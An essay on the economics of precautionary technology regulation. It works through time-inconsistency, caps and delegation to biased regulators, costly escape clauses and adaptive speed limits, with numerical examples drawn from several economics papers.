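Suppose a regulator feels the full harm of 100 if a dangerous technology gets through, but gets credit for only 1 of the 10 units of benefit from a safe one. If q is the probability of danger, this regulator will lift the restriction only when 1 − q is greater than 100q, which means q must be below about 1%. A clear test result leaves q at 2.6%, so the restriction stays and society loses all 5.6 units.

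If the regulator keeps the restriction regardless of the test with probability k, and lifts it regardless with probability p, discretion is worth

5.6 − 17.6p − 5.6k.

Each premature lifting causes about three times as much loss as each undue delay. Premature lifting is the larger error whenever the restriction was right before the test, because the expected loss from lifting it after a bad result must then be larger than the expected gain from lifting it after a good one. But undue delay can still do more damage overall if it happens more often. With p at 10% and k at 60%, the average loss is 1.8 from premature lifting and 3.4 from undue delay. A permanent ban would make undue delay certain, whereas a contingent rule can oblige the regulator to lift the restriction when the test is clear.

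Developers need that obligation as well. Kydland and Prescott's other simple example is patents. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it, but inventors who expected this would have invested less. Similarly, a regulator who has promised to lift a restriction after a developer pays for an expensive test can take the result and ask for another test. Developers who expect this may not pay for the first test.

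Too much patience can undermine a pause between rivals. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) considers a leading country that threatens to restart AI development if another country breaks a joint pause. In its scenario, the risk is 2.3% if the countries cooperate through a 36-month pause and 80% if they race from the start. The leader would therefore rather keep pausing than carry out its threat, so the threat deters nobody, however good the monitoring is. After 6.1 months, safety research has made a race survivable enough for the threat to be credible. With monitoring at its baseline cost, the agreement can then hold only until month 10.4.

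### Learning or temptation?

The analysis above uses the earlier regulator's plan as the standard for judging the later one. The obvious objection is that the later regulator has all the evidence their predecessor had, and the test results too. In constitutional theory, Holmes (1988) asks in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* why a framework ratified two centuries ago should have such power over people's lives today. There is no answer to this in the economic models. Harstad and Kessler follow a common convention and define the best policy as the one that maximises welfare as the first generation sees it.

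Jon Elster, who did much to popularise Ulysses as a model of self-binding, came to doubt that the model suits politics. In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) credits the change to the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who had objected that politicians try to bind only other people. Elster finds this too stark, but closer to the truth than the idea that constitutions are essentially acts of self-binding. Ulysses himself also constrained others, by putting wax in the rowers' ears.

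Harstad and Kessler's model supports Elster's claim. If governments have no bias towards the present, at most three countries will join a treaty that fully accounts for the harm members do to each other. If governments have a present bias of β = 0.8, and pollution does a tenth as much harm in each other country as at home, up to eight will join. The extra members join partly to bind their successors. But since every later government would also want to bind its successors, that wish is poor evidence that the successors need to be bound.

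The objection is strongest against fixed rules, but it does not distinguish changes in what the regulator knows from changes in what the regulator wants. One way to separate them is to ask whether the earlier decision-maker would have agreed to the change if shown the same evidence. In the example of the official who counts the harm as 100 and the successor who counts it as 30, if the test result lowers the probability of danger to 5%, the first official would have agreed to lift the restriction, so the successor is acting on what they have learned. If the result lowers it only to 15%, the first official would have refused, so the evidence cannot justify the change.

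Whether a later regulator has relaxed a restriction too soon should depend on what the earlier official would have agreed to in advance. Faced with a finished plant and a 12% probability of danger, the earlier official would also lift the restriction. But they would not have written a rule at the start that lifted it at 12%, because that rule would have encouraged companies to build. The same test should apply to the urn example, since the person who planned to pick red would also switch to black on hearing the news.

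A change that fails the test is not always wrong. The earlier official may have been frightened or badly advised, as Schelling feared. Voters may also have come to accept more risk, and the European Commission treats the acceptable level of risk as a political choice. A government elected on that basis can fairly lift the restriction at 15%, but it should defend the decision as a change in how much risk to accept, not as a finding that the technology is safe. Others can hold the government to this only if the first official recorded, before the results came in, how much harm they feared and what probability of danger they would accept.

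## Can a fixed cap be worth having if it ignores new evidence?

An official can share all of a predecessor's aims and still undo a good policy by misreading the evidence. In *Institutional Design For Environmental Acts*, Guillouet and Martimort (2026) model a succession of such officials and ask whether a constitution should impose a cap that nobody can adjust for a time, even if new evidence arrives. By Good's theorem, such a cap cannot help officials who update their beliefs correctly, so any benefit must come from limiting the harm done by those who don't. Guillouet and Martimort have revised the model several times since 2019, and at first they concluded that the cap was never worth having.

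### A tipping point that nobody can see

In the model, a society decides at every moment how much to engage in a risky activity, such as burning fossil fuels. An activity level of x brings a net benefit of ζx − x²/2 a year, which is highest when x equals ζ. Guillouet and Martimort call ζ the myopic level, because someone who cared only about the present would choose it. But activity also adds to a stock that never shrinks. Once the stock passes a tipping point, a catastrophe may strike at any moment, at a rate of Δ a year, ending all further benefits.

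Nobody knows where the tipping point is. With probability q it is at zero, in which case the danger began as soon as the activity did. Otherwise it is at a known higher level, and there is no danger until the stock reaches it.

The only evidence is that no catastrophe has happened yet. If the danger has begun, society survives for t years with probability e^(−Δt). If it has not, society is sure to survive. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the danger has begun, given t years of survival, is

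q(t) = q e^(−Δt) / (1 − q + q e^(−Δt)).

Suppose that q is 0.5 and Δ is 0.1 a year. After ten years e^(−Δt) is about 0.368, so

q(10) = 0.184 / (0.5 + 0.184) ≈ 0.27.

After twenty years the probability is down to about 0.12.

Survival provides evidence more slowly than a good test does. In the running example, a clear test result multiplies the odds of danger by 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105. With Δ at 0.1, it takes about 22 years of survival to shift the odds that far, and if the catastrophe rate were 1% a year, it would take about 225 years.

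### Why good news calls for restraint

In this model, each year without a catastrophe is a reason to tighten the restriction, even though good news about a danger is usually a reason to relax one. Once society has passed the tipping point, more activity cannot make a catastrophe any more likely, so the myopic level is best. If the tipping point is still ahead, every unit of activity brings it closer, and society should hold back. Each year of survival makes it more likely that the tipping point is still ahead, which strengthens the case for holding back.

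Guillouet and Martimort (2026), in *Acting in the Darkness*, calculate the best path for a society that makes no mistakes. In their example, the myopic level is 2, the higher tipping point is at a stock of 10, the discount rate is 1%, and Δ is 1. If the tipping point is certainly ahead, activity should start at about 0.59 and fall to 0.20 just before the stock reaches it. Activity falls because each unit uses up the same amount of the remaining room, and a society that discounts the future prefers the benefits early. The stock reaches the tipping point after about 25 years, compared with 5 at the myopic level.

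If there is a 90% chance that the danger has already begun, activity should start at 1.85, close to the myopic level. Five years of survival reduce that chance to about 6%, and by then activity should have fallen to about 0.5.

In this model, society eventually passes the tipping point even on the best path, so precaution only postpones the danger. The catastrophe also does no harm beyond cutting off the benefits, whereas the harm in the running example is ten times the benefit. Guillouet and Martimort expect that adding a further loss from the catastrophe would strengthen the case for a cap.

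### The planner and the office-holders

To see what officials get wrong, Guillouet and Martimort compare them with a planner who remembers the whole history. When the stock is X, the planner's best activity level is

σ(X) = ζ + W′(X) + [q′(X) / (1 − q(X))] × [W(X) − φ(X)].

Here W is what the planner expects the future to be worth, φ is what the same plan is worth if the danger has already begun, and a prime marks the rate of change as the stock grows.

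The term W′ is the irreversibility effect. It is negative because a larger stock permanently reduces the room left before the tipping point.

The last term, the pseudo-learning effect, is also negative. If society goes more slowly, it has survived for longer by the time it reaches any given stock, so it can be more confident that the tipping point is still ahead and worth avoiding. Guillouet and Martimort say "pseudo" because no signal ever arrives. In this version of the model the belief depends only on how much time has passed, so going slowly leaves more room to use what society learns but does not speed up the learning.

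Authority does not stay with the planner, though. It passes through a succession of office-holders, each in power for only an instant. They see the current stock, but each starts afresh with the same probability p that the danger has begun, and ignores how long society has already survived. Guillouet and Martimort suggest that institutions may have short memories, or that politicians may cater to voters with distorted beliefs. The office-holders choose

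σ\*(X) = ζ + W\*′(X),

where W\* is the value of the future as they see it. They still allow for irreversibility, but the pseudo-learning term has gone, because their belief is the same however long society has survived.

Guillouet and Martimort assume that a constitution cannot spell out a full contingent rule. It can only require a set level of activity for a brief period at the start, after which the office-holders are free to choose. The best level to require is

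σ\*(0) + [(p − q) / (1 − p)] × [W\*′(0) − φ\*′(0)],

where φ\* is what the office-holders' policy is worth if the danger has already begun. Guillouet and Martimort prove that the last bracket is negative if the higher tipping point is either very near or very far away. If p is greater than q, the required level is then below what the office-holders would choose, so the constitution should impose a cap. If p is less than q, it should impose a minimum.

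When the higher tipping point is very near, the equations simplify. As a share of the myopic level, the office-holders choose

s = √(1 − (1 − p)Δ/(r + Δ)),

where r is the discount rate, and the best level to require is

s − (p − q)Δ / (2s(r + Δ)).

With q at 0.5, Δ at 0.1 and r at 2.5%, this gives:

| Office-holders' probability that the danger has begun | Activity they choose | Best requirement at the start |
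|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (too pessimistic) | 92% of the myopic level | Cap of 79% |
| 0.5 (correct) | 77% | None |
| 0.2 (too optimistic) | 60% | Minimum of 80% |

Here the pessimists need a cap because they think society has probably passed the tipping point and has little left to protect, although people usually expect pessimists to be cautious. The optimists give up too much of the benefit because they think caution can still prevent the danger.

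### How the conclusion changed

The first version, in Guillouet and Martimort's *Precaution, Information and Time-Inconsistency* (2019), had a single decision-maker and no biased officials. The decision-maker chooses again at every moment, guided only by the size of the stock, and keeps wanting to raise activity above the level planned earlier, so there is a commitment problem for a restriction to solve. Guillouet and Martimort nevertheless concluded that fixing activity for a period is never optimal, because it means ignoring useful information. But their proof shows only that a short commitment is worse than none, and does not cover long ones.

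Within a year, Martimort and Guillouet (2020) had found an exception, using much the same set-up. *Precaution, Information and Time-Inconsistency* defines the precautionary principle as a cap that nobody can adjust for a fixed period, and gives a four-year Swiss ban on growing genetically modified crops as an example. They proved that such a cap is optimal if the decision-maker's activity would otherwise start high and then fall. This happens when the tipping point is unlikely to lie at a low stock, because the danger then seems so remote that the decision-maker starts too fast. The cap would be useless if society could see when it had passed the tipping point, because the decision-maker would then keep to the original plan.

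Guillouet and Martimort (2022), in *Acting in the Darkness*, found that the restriction became harmful again in a version of their model where later decision-makers know more. If these successors know the size of the stock and the policy that produced it, they can work out how long the stock took to build up, and therefore how much survival should reassure them. They then follow the best possible path without any commitment.

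The restriction also differed from a fixed-period cap, because it was a rule that permanently set the level of activity for each level of the stock. Guillouet and Martimort found that such a rule keeps activity too low for too long. The stock then grows slowly, so people go on believing that the tipping point is ahead, and this belief seems to justify the low activity.

Guillouet and Martimort (2024) showed in *Acting in the Darkness*, first issued in 2023, that excessive caution also arises without an imposed restriction when officials cannot observe what their predecessors did. The paper's abstract describes the effect on welfare as minor.

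The January 2026 version made the cap useful by again changing the assumptions about successors. Successors no longer infer anything from past survival, and their initial belief may be wrong. Guillouet and Martimort also limited the tipping point to two possible positions and replaced the rule for the whole path with a brief requirement at the start. They had anticipated the main change, the one to successors, in 2022, when they suggested that a restriction might help if successors were not fully rational and became too pessimistic.

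The minimum levels are harder to reconcile with Guillouet and Martimort's earlier work. In 2019, 2020 and 2022 they discussed politicians with different preferences who take turns in office. A politician who feared a catastrophe might want to cap the activity of less careful successors, but one who did not would equally want to force cautious successors to do more. Guillouet and Martimort objected that nobody observes such a "Reverse Precautionary Principle", and took this as a reason to doubt the political explanation. In 2026 they accept that their own model calls for a reverse principle when officials are too optimistic, but do not explain why real examples are missing.

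### How far the result reaches

The 2026 proof covers a requirement that lasts for a vanishingly short time. It shows whether a constitution should raise or lower initial activity, but not for how long, so it gives no reason to prefer a three-year pause to a three-week one. The 2020 version found that the cap should last for some time, but gave no figure. In both versions, the cap limits activity without banning it. In the example above, even the most pessimistic officials could carry on at 79% of the myopic level.

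An early cap also does little about the officials' poor memory, because they have no past survival to forget at the start. The early cap corrects a mistaken starting belief, and the formula gives no cap if p equals q. The case for a cap on forgetful officials grows with time. Suppose they correctly put the probability at 0.5 at the start and still do ten years later, when the planner's probability has fallen to 0.27. If the higher tipping point is very close by then, they will choose 77% of the myopic level. Repeating the calculation with 0.27 in place of q gives a cap of about 66%.

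Guillouet and Martimort suggest that the best policy may be more conservative early, when society has learned little. This is hard to reconcile with the path they published a month later, on which activity starts high and falls the longer society survives. An early cap may still be right if officials would otherwise start even higher, but the planner would not begin with the strictest limit and then relax it.

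The formula also gives the right cap only if the planner's probability is correct. Suppose the drafters of the constitution put the probability at 0.2, while the office-holders correctly put it at 0.5. The drafters would cap activity at 62% of the myopic level, when the right cap would be 77%. A government that wants to justify a cap on these grounds therefore needs a reason to trust its own probability more than its successors'.

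The result that pessimists need a cap depends on the assumption that activity does no further damage after the tipping point. If there were a second tipping point further on, officials who thought they had passed the first would still have a reason to limit activity. They would also have a reason if society could reduce the stock. Guillouet and Martimort note that such a society might cut its activity just after passing a known tipping point, to get back below it. For a technology whose harm keeps growing with use, pessimistic officials would probably be the cautious ones.

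The model is least informative about the situation that most precautionary restrictions are meant for, in which researchers may find that the feared danger never existed. In the model, the activity is either dangerous already or will become so at a known stock, so nobody can discover that it was safe all along, and nobody runs tests. In 2022 Guillouet and Martimort considered what would happen if science provided outside signals about the tipping point. Successors who looked only at the stock would no longer follow the best path, but a rule fixed in advance would also ignore the new information, just when it mattered more. In February 2026 they left such signals for future work and conjectured that activity should rise as better information confirmed that society had passed the tipping point.

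The model can therefore support limiting early activity while little is known and later officials are likely to misjudge the odds. It doesn't support keeping that limit when a sound test result counts against it, because the model doesn't include the possibility of such a result.

Guillouet and Martimort also suggest a remedy that doesn't require anyone to ignore evidence. They argue that independent agencies with long horizons, or legal duties to keep learning, would preserve what earlier officials knew and reduce the need for blunt caps. In the example with the forgetful office-holders, an official who had kept track of the ten years of survival would hold a belief of 0.27 instead of 0.5. With the tipping point very near, that official would choose about 64% of the myopic level without any cap, slightly less than the 66% the cap would have allowed.

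## How much discretion should a regulator keep?

Guillouet and Martimort's office-holders share the planner's goals but know less. By contrast, a regulator who reviews a restriction on a new technology has usually seen evidence that the people who wrote it had not, but elections, lobbying or impatience may lead the regulator to allow more of the activity than that evidence supports.

Economists treat how much freedom to give such a regulator as a problem of delegation. A principal decides which actions to permit, and a better-informed agent with somewhat different aims chooses among them. For a precautionary restriction, the principal is the legislature that writes it, and the agent is the regulator who later applies it. Much of this research builds on the work of Bengt Holmström, whose papers include *On The Theory of Delegation*.

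Deciding how much discretion to give a regulator is hard only if the regulator has both better information than the rule's drafters and a bias. Halac and Yared (2014), in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Persistent Shocks*, make this point about government spending. If the government knew nothing that the constitution's drafters did not, the drafters could fix the best level of spending themselves. If the government had no bias, they could leave spending to it. Halac and Yared add that a rule cannot depend on evidence that its enforcers are unable to verify, even if everyone can see it. Much of what regulators learn about a new technology is hard to verify in this sense, because it consists of expert judgement and inconclusive studies.

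### Discretion or a fixed level

Suppose a new crop may cross with wild plants, so a legislature limits the area farmers can plant. Before the next season, the regulator will learn the ideal area, θ thousand hectares, from new evidence. If farmers plant x thousand hectares, society loses (x − θ)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The regulator leans towards too much planting and allows θ + b, where b > 0.

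With full discretion, the error is always b, so the loss is b². If the legislature fixes the area in advance, its best choice is the average of θ, and the expected loss is the variance of θ, V. Discretion is therefore better whenever b² is less than V.

If θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, V is 10²/12, or 8.33. A regulator who always allows 2 too much (b = 2) loses b², or 4, so discretion is better than a fixed level even though the regulator gets every decision wrong. The fixed level is better only if b is above about 2.9.

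V measures only the variation that the regulator will learn about. If the evidence resolves a share R of the uncertainty about the ideal area, the rest causes the same loss whether or not the area is fixed, so the legislature should compare b² with 8.33R. When b is 2, discretion is better once the evidence resolves more than 48% of the uncertainty. Better science therefore weakens the case for fixing the area. But when b is 3, b² is 9, which exceeds 8.33, so discretion would not be better even with perfect evidence. When b is 0, discretion is better with any informative evidence, as Good's theorem implies.

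### Why a cap does better than either

A legislature that knows about the bias can't correct for it by approving 2 less than the regulator asks for, because the regulator would ask for 2 more. It can instead rule out some choices altogether, and the simplest way is a cap. The terms of the cap are fixed, but the regulator has discretion below it.

Under a cap of c, the regulator allows θ + 2 if that is below c, and otherwise allows c. Moving the cap slightly matters only when it binds, which is when θ is above c − 2, so the best cap equals the average θ in those cases. The average of θ between c − 2 and 10 is (c + 8)/2, which equals c when the cap is 8.

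The cap binds 40% of the time, when θ is between 6 and 10. The error is then at most 2 in either direction, and the average loss is 1.33. The other 60% of the time, the regulator overshoots by 2 as before and the loss is 4. The expected loss is

0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1.33 = 2.93.

The same calculation for other values of b gives this table:

| Overshoot, b | Loss with discretion | Loss with the best fixed level | Best cap | Loss with the best cap |
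|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8.33 | 9 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 4 | 8.33 | 8 | 2.93 |
| 3 | 9 | 8.33 | 7 | 5.40 |
| 5 | 25 | 8.33 | 5 | 8.33 |

The cap does better than a fixed level because it lets the regulator respond to bad news. When the evidence calls for a small area, the regulator cuts planting, though not by quite enough. A fixed level would prevent that cut. A minimum would not help, since it would bind only when the regulator wanted to allow very little, and even that is too much. Once b reaches 5, the regulator always wants at least as much as the cap allows, so the cap becomes a fixed level.

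Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, proved that a limit of this kind is always part of the best arrangement in a more general model. They start with a person who will later learn how urgently they need money, but will also be tempted to spend too much. The later self weighs spending c against savings k by

θU(c) + βW(k),

where θ is the urgency of the need and β is below 1. The earlier self would use the same formula without β. The best arrangement always includes a minimum level of saving. Amador and colleagues apply the same mathematics to a government that overvalues public spending, for which the limit is a cap on spending. The stronger the temptation, the tighter the limit should be.

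They explain the result by looking at the most extreme choices. If the ideal area is never more than 10, no evidence could justify planting 11, so the legislature loses nothing by forbidding it. The best cap is below 10 because a regulator who asks for 9.5 has evidence that supports only 7.5. Forbidding 9.5 sometimes stops a regulator with good evidence from allowing enough planting, but at the top of the range the benefit of preventing too much planting outweighs that loss.

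A cap may not be all that the legislature needs. Amador and colleagues found that it is enough if the probability density f of the need θ does not fall too steeply below the point where the limit binds:

θf′(θ)/f(θ) ≥ −(2 − β)/(1 − β).

If β is 0.8, the right-hand side is −6, so the density may fall by up to about 6% for each 1% rise in θ. Almost any distribution meets this condition when the temptation is weak. Alonso and Matouschek (2008) similarly found in *Optimal delegation* that letting the agent choose freely within a single range is best if the agent's aims are close enough to the principal's.

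When the condition fails, the legislature may do better by forbidding intermediate choices. Suppose the ideal area is either 0 or 5, with equal probability, and b is still 2. With a cap of 5, the regulator allows 2 when the ideal is 0, so the expected loss is 2. If the law permits only 0 or 5, a regulator who wants 2 will choose 0 because it is closer, and the expected loss falls to zero. This works because the gap between the two permitted levels is more than twice b. Staged scaling with a few large steps may restrain a biased regulator in the same way, if the evidence tends to point clearly to one step or another.

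Under squared losses, too much activity is as bad as too little by the same amount, which is seldom true of a technology that could do irreversible harm. If society weighs an excess four times as heavily as a shortfall of the same size, and the regulator still overshoots by 2, the best cap falls from 8 to 6.

### When nobody knows the regulator's bias

The legislature usually cannot measure b, and the next regulator may be one who would keep a restriction too long. Laussel and Long (2019) study a constitution that must bind a politician whose preferred policy is unknown. They find that the constitution should set both a minimum and a maximum, with a wider range between them when the state of the world is more uncertain.

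In the crop example, suppose the regulator is equally likely to allow 2 too much or 2 too little. The best limits are then a maximum of 8 and a minimum of 2. The maximum never binds the over-cautious regulator, and the minimum never binds the lax one, so the expected loss is 2.93 whichever takes office. A legislature can therefore guard against both undue delay and premature lifting, but only by forcing some activity to go ahead. It could not do this if even a small amount might cause a catastrophe.

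Now suppose the regulator certainly leans towards too much planting, but the overshoot is equally likely to be 1 or 3. The best cap is about 7.8, slightly below the cap of 8 for a known overshoot of 2, because large overshoots do disproportionate damage. *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* finds that a single cap for everyone is best if the principal's utility is concave enough, which broadly means that large errors are much worse than small ones. It is then not worthwhile for the legislature to offer regulators a choice of terms that would reveal their bias.

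### Escape clauses that cost something to use

A cap chosen for ordinary years can do great harm in an extraordinary one. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a blight will destroy the usual crop, and that the ideal area for the new crop would then be 30. Under a cap of 8, the loss in that year would be 22², or 484, which adds 24.2 to the expected loss. The legislature could raise the cap to 30, but the cap would then not restrain the regulator in ordinary years, and the expected loss would be 3.8.

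An ordinary escape clause, such as the one in Anthropic's scaling policy, requires somebody to confirm that the specified circumstances have arisen. Economists have studied a different design, in which the policymaker may break the rule at any time but incurs a penalty. If the penalty is the right size, the policymaker will break the rule only in an emergency, and nobody else needs to verify the evidence.

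Suppose that the regulator measures their own loss by the squared distance from the area they want. In an ordinary year, they want at most 12, so exceeding the cap of 8 is worth no more than 4², or 16, to them. In a blight year they want 32, and exceeding the cap is worth 24², or 576. Any price between 16 and 576 will therefore make them keep to the cap in ordinary years and break it in a blight. The expected loss is

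0.95 × 2.93 + 0.05 × 4 = 2.99.

If the legislature had known that a blight would require exactly 30, it could have permitted 30 as a second option. The escape clause is useful in emergencies when nobody can predict the right response.

The political scientist Susanne Lohmann developed a version for central banks in 1992 and summarises it in *Why Do Institutions Matter?* (2003). A government hands monetary policy to a conservative central banker but can dismiss or override the banker if it accepts a penalty. When a severe shock hits, the banker gives way just enough that overriding is not worth the penalty, so the government gets some flexibility without ever incurring that penalty.

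If an agency controlled planting and the government could override it at a cost of 16, the agency could hold planting to 8 in every ordinary year. In a blight year, the government would want 32 and would override anything below 28, so the agency would allow 28. This requires the agency to see the same evidence as the government and to know at what point the government would override it.

Someone also has to penalize a policymaker for breaking a commitment. For Lohmann, audiences do this, and each kind of audience has a weakness. Voters can remove a government, but they can only follow simple events such as a devaluation, and they may punish a justified devaluation as severely as an unjustified one. Specialists can tell a good reason from an excuse, but there are too few of them to do a government much harm. Lohmann's example is the specialists who followed the Bundesbank, Germany's central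 bank. The bank announced a monetary target every year from 1973 and regularly missed it, but it explained why to people who understood, and its reputation did not suffer.

Obstfeld (1991), in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, adds two warnings. First, the penalty for breaking the rule must fall on the policymaker personally. A penalty that society as a whole bears may make the policymaker break the rule less often, but it cannot by itself bring their choices into line with the best rule. Second, even the right penalty may not be enough, because expectations can be self-fulfilling. In Obstfeld's model, a government promises a fixed exchange rate but can devalue if it accepts a personal penalty. If workers expect a devaluation, they demand higher wages, which raises unemployment, and the government then devalues to bring it down.

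Obstfeld gives an example in which the same penalty for devaluing can lead to either of two outcomes. In the better one, the government devalues 13.5% of the time and the loss on Obstfeld's index is 1.90, compared with 2.16 for an exchange rate that can never change. In the worse one, it devalues 44.6% of the time and the loss is 2.65. In another example, where the temptation to devalue is weaker and the government is less willing to give in, only the better outcome is possible. A technology restriction could fail in the same way if companies expected the regulator to invoke the escape clause and built their plants early.

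A regulator will break an ordinary cap whenever it gains more from doing so than it loses from the penalty. *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Self-Enforcement* (Halac and Yared, 2017) studies rules that a government will follow only if it prefers complying to the punishment for a breach. *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Limited Enforcement* (Halac and Yared, 2022) considers rules backed by penalties of limited size. In the crop example without the blight, the penalty must impose a loss of at least 16 on the regulator for a cap of 8 to hold in every case. If the largest available penalty imposes a loss of only 9, the regulator will break that cap whenever the ideal area is above 9. The legislature could instead raise the cap to 9, which the regulator would always obey. The expected loss is 3.1 either way, but the higher cap doesn't get people used to breaches.

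### Adjustment rules in climate policy

An adjustment rule sets out in advance how a policy such as a carbon tax will change with circumstances. Jakob and Brunner (2014) analyse such a rule for climate policy in *Optimal Commitment Under Uncertainty*. In their model, firms and a regulator move in turn, and nobody yet knows how much damage climate change will do. Committing to a fixed target for cutting emissions reduces the risk that the regulator will go back on the policy, but it also prevents the regulator from responding to what scientists learn. The regulator can do better by committing to an adjustment rule instead.

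The firm from the earlier carbon tax example can spend €60 million on equipment that avoids a million tonnes of emissions. Suppose next year's research will estimate the damage from each tonne at either €40 or €120, with equal probability. Under an adjustment rule, the tax will equal the new estimate. The firm expects a tax of €80 per tonne on average, so it still buys the equipment. Under discretion, as before, it would expect a cut to €20 and keep its old plant.

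A tax fixed at €80 would also persuade the firm to invest, but it would be too high or too low whatever the research found. A second firm that can cut its emissions at any time for €100 a tonne would never do so at that tax, even if each tonne turned out to do €120 of damage. Under the adjustment rule, it would cut them, but only if the damage was found to be that high.

The rule works only if the government does not control the estimate, since it could otherwise press the scientists for a lower one. Like any contingent rule, it also covers only the kind of evidence its drafters expected.

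If every relevant finding could be verified, discretion would have no advantage. Amador and colleagues note that a contract could then specify the right action for each finding and avoid all temptation. In practice, a rule can often use part of the evidence. Suppose an independent laboratory can establish only whether the ideal area for the new crop is above or below 5, while the regulator learns the exact figure. The law could set a cap of 3 after a low result and 8 after a high one, and let the regulator choose any area up to the cap. Even this crude test reduces the expected loss from 2.93 to 1.87, and the legislature does not have to describe the rest of the evidence.

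### A bias that returns every year

Restrictions can last for many years, so a biased regulator may have to decide repeatedly. Halac and Yared's 2014 paper models this case with a government that is tempted to overspend every year and privately learns how valuable that year's spending would be. If one year's need revealed nothing about the next year's, the best long-term plan would set a simple limit each year, and no later government would want to change the plan before learning that year's need.

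But needs usually persist, and so do the dangers of a technology. Halac and Yared found that when needs persist, the best long-term plan gives a government that spends heavily this year an excessively loose limit next year. This deters a government with low needs from spending heavily, because its needs will probably stay low and it knows that its successor would waste the extra freedom. A government with a real need has less to fear from a loose limit, since its successor will probably need the money.

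This plan is time inconsistent, because the next government would rather tighten the limit than carry out the threat. In the long run, it can also push a government into as much debt as it can carry. It would be a poor way to discipline a regulator of a dangerous technology, because the threat would be a year with too little restraint, which could do irreversible harm.

Halac and Yared also describe the rule that each government would choose if it could not bind its successors beyond the coming year. This rule limits debt based only on the existing debt and the previous year's need. A similar rule for a technology would set a new cap each year, based on past activity and the last round of evidence. The legislature would only have to set each year's cap before that year's evidence arrived and before the temptation to exceed it arose, rather than commit itself for decades.

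## Can a limit follow the evidence and still be credible?

In the delegation models, the regulator knows more than the legislature. The firm developing a technology may know more than either, and it usually bears only part of the harm. In *Technology Speed Limits*, the economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo propose a limit for this situation. The limit changes as evidence arrives, and a regulator with stable aims never has a reason to abandon it partway, so nobody needs to bind the regulator to it.

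### Two ways of learning

A regulator can learn about a technology by letting its scale grow, which Koh and Sanguanmoo call learning by doing, or by holding its scale steady while time passes, which they call learning by waiting. For example, giving a new drug to a million patients instead of a thousand may reveal a rare side effect, while following the first thousand patients for ten years may reveal one that takes years to appear.

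In the model, nobody can scale a technology back once its use has expanded, so learning by doing risks locking society into a dangerous one. Learning by waiting avoids that risk but delays the benefits of a safe technology. Some evidence requires both, such as evidence of a side effect that is rare and slow to appear.

### A limit that rises after good news

An adaptive speed limit sets a maximum scale for each year, based on what the regulator knows by then. The firm may choose any scale up to the maximum without paying a charge, but may not exceed it. Good news can raise the maximum, but because scale cannot fall, bad news can only stop it from rising.

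To find the right limits, the regulator works out what they would do if they controlled the technology themselves and had only their own information. If ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on are the scales in successive years, they would maximise the expected value of

v(θ, ℓ₁) + d·v(θ, ℓ₂) + d²·v(θ, ℓ₃) + …

Here v is society's payoff for the year, θ indicates whether the technology is safe or dangerous, and d is a constant discount factor. The scales in this plan become the limits.

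Suppose a technology can operate at trial scale or full scale, and is dangerous with probability 0.2, as in the running example. Society's payoffs for each year are:

| Scale | If safe | If dangerous | Expected value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trial | 4 | −6 | 2 |
| Full | 10 | −100 | −12 |

The test from the running example gives its result after one year at any scale, and the plan covers two years with no discounting. Starting at trial scale is worth 2 in the first year. If the test clears the technology, the regulator allows full scale, which contributes 5.6, as before. If it does not, the technology stays at trial scale, which contributes 0.04 × 4 − 0.18 × 6 = −0.92. The plan is worth 6.68 in total.

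The adaptive speed limit is trial scale in the first year, rising to full scale only after a clear result. This is worth 6.68. A fixed limit of trial scale for both years is worth 4, so following the evidence adds 2.68. Waiting for the test before starting is worth 5.6, and going to full scale immediately is worth −24. After a failed test, the probability of danger is 82% and the regulator would like to shut the technology down, but can only keep the limit at trial scale.

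### Why the firm may go slower but not faster

Suppose the firm gets all the benefit but bears only a tenth of the harm. Without a limit, it would go to full scale at once. With the limit, a firm that knows no more than the regulator goes right up to it, and society gets 6.68.

A firm with information of its own might choose to go slower. Over a single year, the firm gains from a trial if the probability of danger is below 87%, while society gains only if it is below 40%. If the firm doesn't start, it must have learned something bad enough that society wouldn't want to start either. It may also hold back because it expects useful news next year, and Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this caution also benefits society. If the firm knew for certain whether the technology was safe, it would never start a dangerous one, and the value to society would rise from 6.68 to 10.96.

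A firm's wish to go faster is much less informative. In the second year, the firm gains from moving to full scale if the probability of danger is below 39%, but society gains only if it is below 6%. A firm that asks for a higher limit may think the probability is 1% or 30%, and the regulator cannot tell which.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, call the second kind of confidence weak optimism. They show that without a hard limit, the worst kind of learning for society is the kind where every stage without a disaster makes the firm just confident enough to continue. Suppose the firm stays at trial scale because the probability of danger is 45%. A year without an accident lowers that probability to 35%, so the firm goes to full scale, and society's expected payoff for the next year is 29 lower than at trial scale. Society would have done better if the firm had learned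 nothing. Koh and Sanguanmoo use this result to challenge the argument by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that gradual release is the best way to make AI systems safe.

*Technology Speed Limits* proves that the adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case result, whatever the firm privately learns and however much more willing it is than society to take risks. The firm may know nothing that the regulator doesn't, and then no scheme can beat the regulator's own best plan, so no scheme can guarantee more than 6.68 in the example. The speed limit guarantees 6.68 because the firm can depart from the plan only by going slower, and it does so only when that is at least as good for society.

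### Why the regulator would not change the scheme

Koh and Sanguanmoo also considered schemes that keep the same limit but add taxes or payments below it. A tax that rises with scale rewards firms for going slowly, but it can also stop a firm from expanding after good news. After a clear test, moving from trial to full scale is worth 3.4 a year to society, but a firm will not make the move if its own profit from it is smaller than the tax. The regulator does not know how large that profit is, so even a small tax weakens the guarantee.

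A payment for reaching the limit does not weaken the limit, since a firm with no extra information would go that far anyway. But the regulator would later want to cancel the payment, because cancelling it helps in some cases and does no harm in the others. Suppose the firm learns from its research that the probability of danger is 90%. It would not start the trial without a payment, but with a payment of 1 it does, and society expects to lose 5 in the first year alone.

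The second theorem is that only the plain speed limit gives the best worst-case result and is time-consistent. Adding a payment that the firm receives whatever it does makes no difference. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove this for technologies with a finite number of possible scales.

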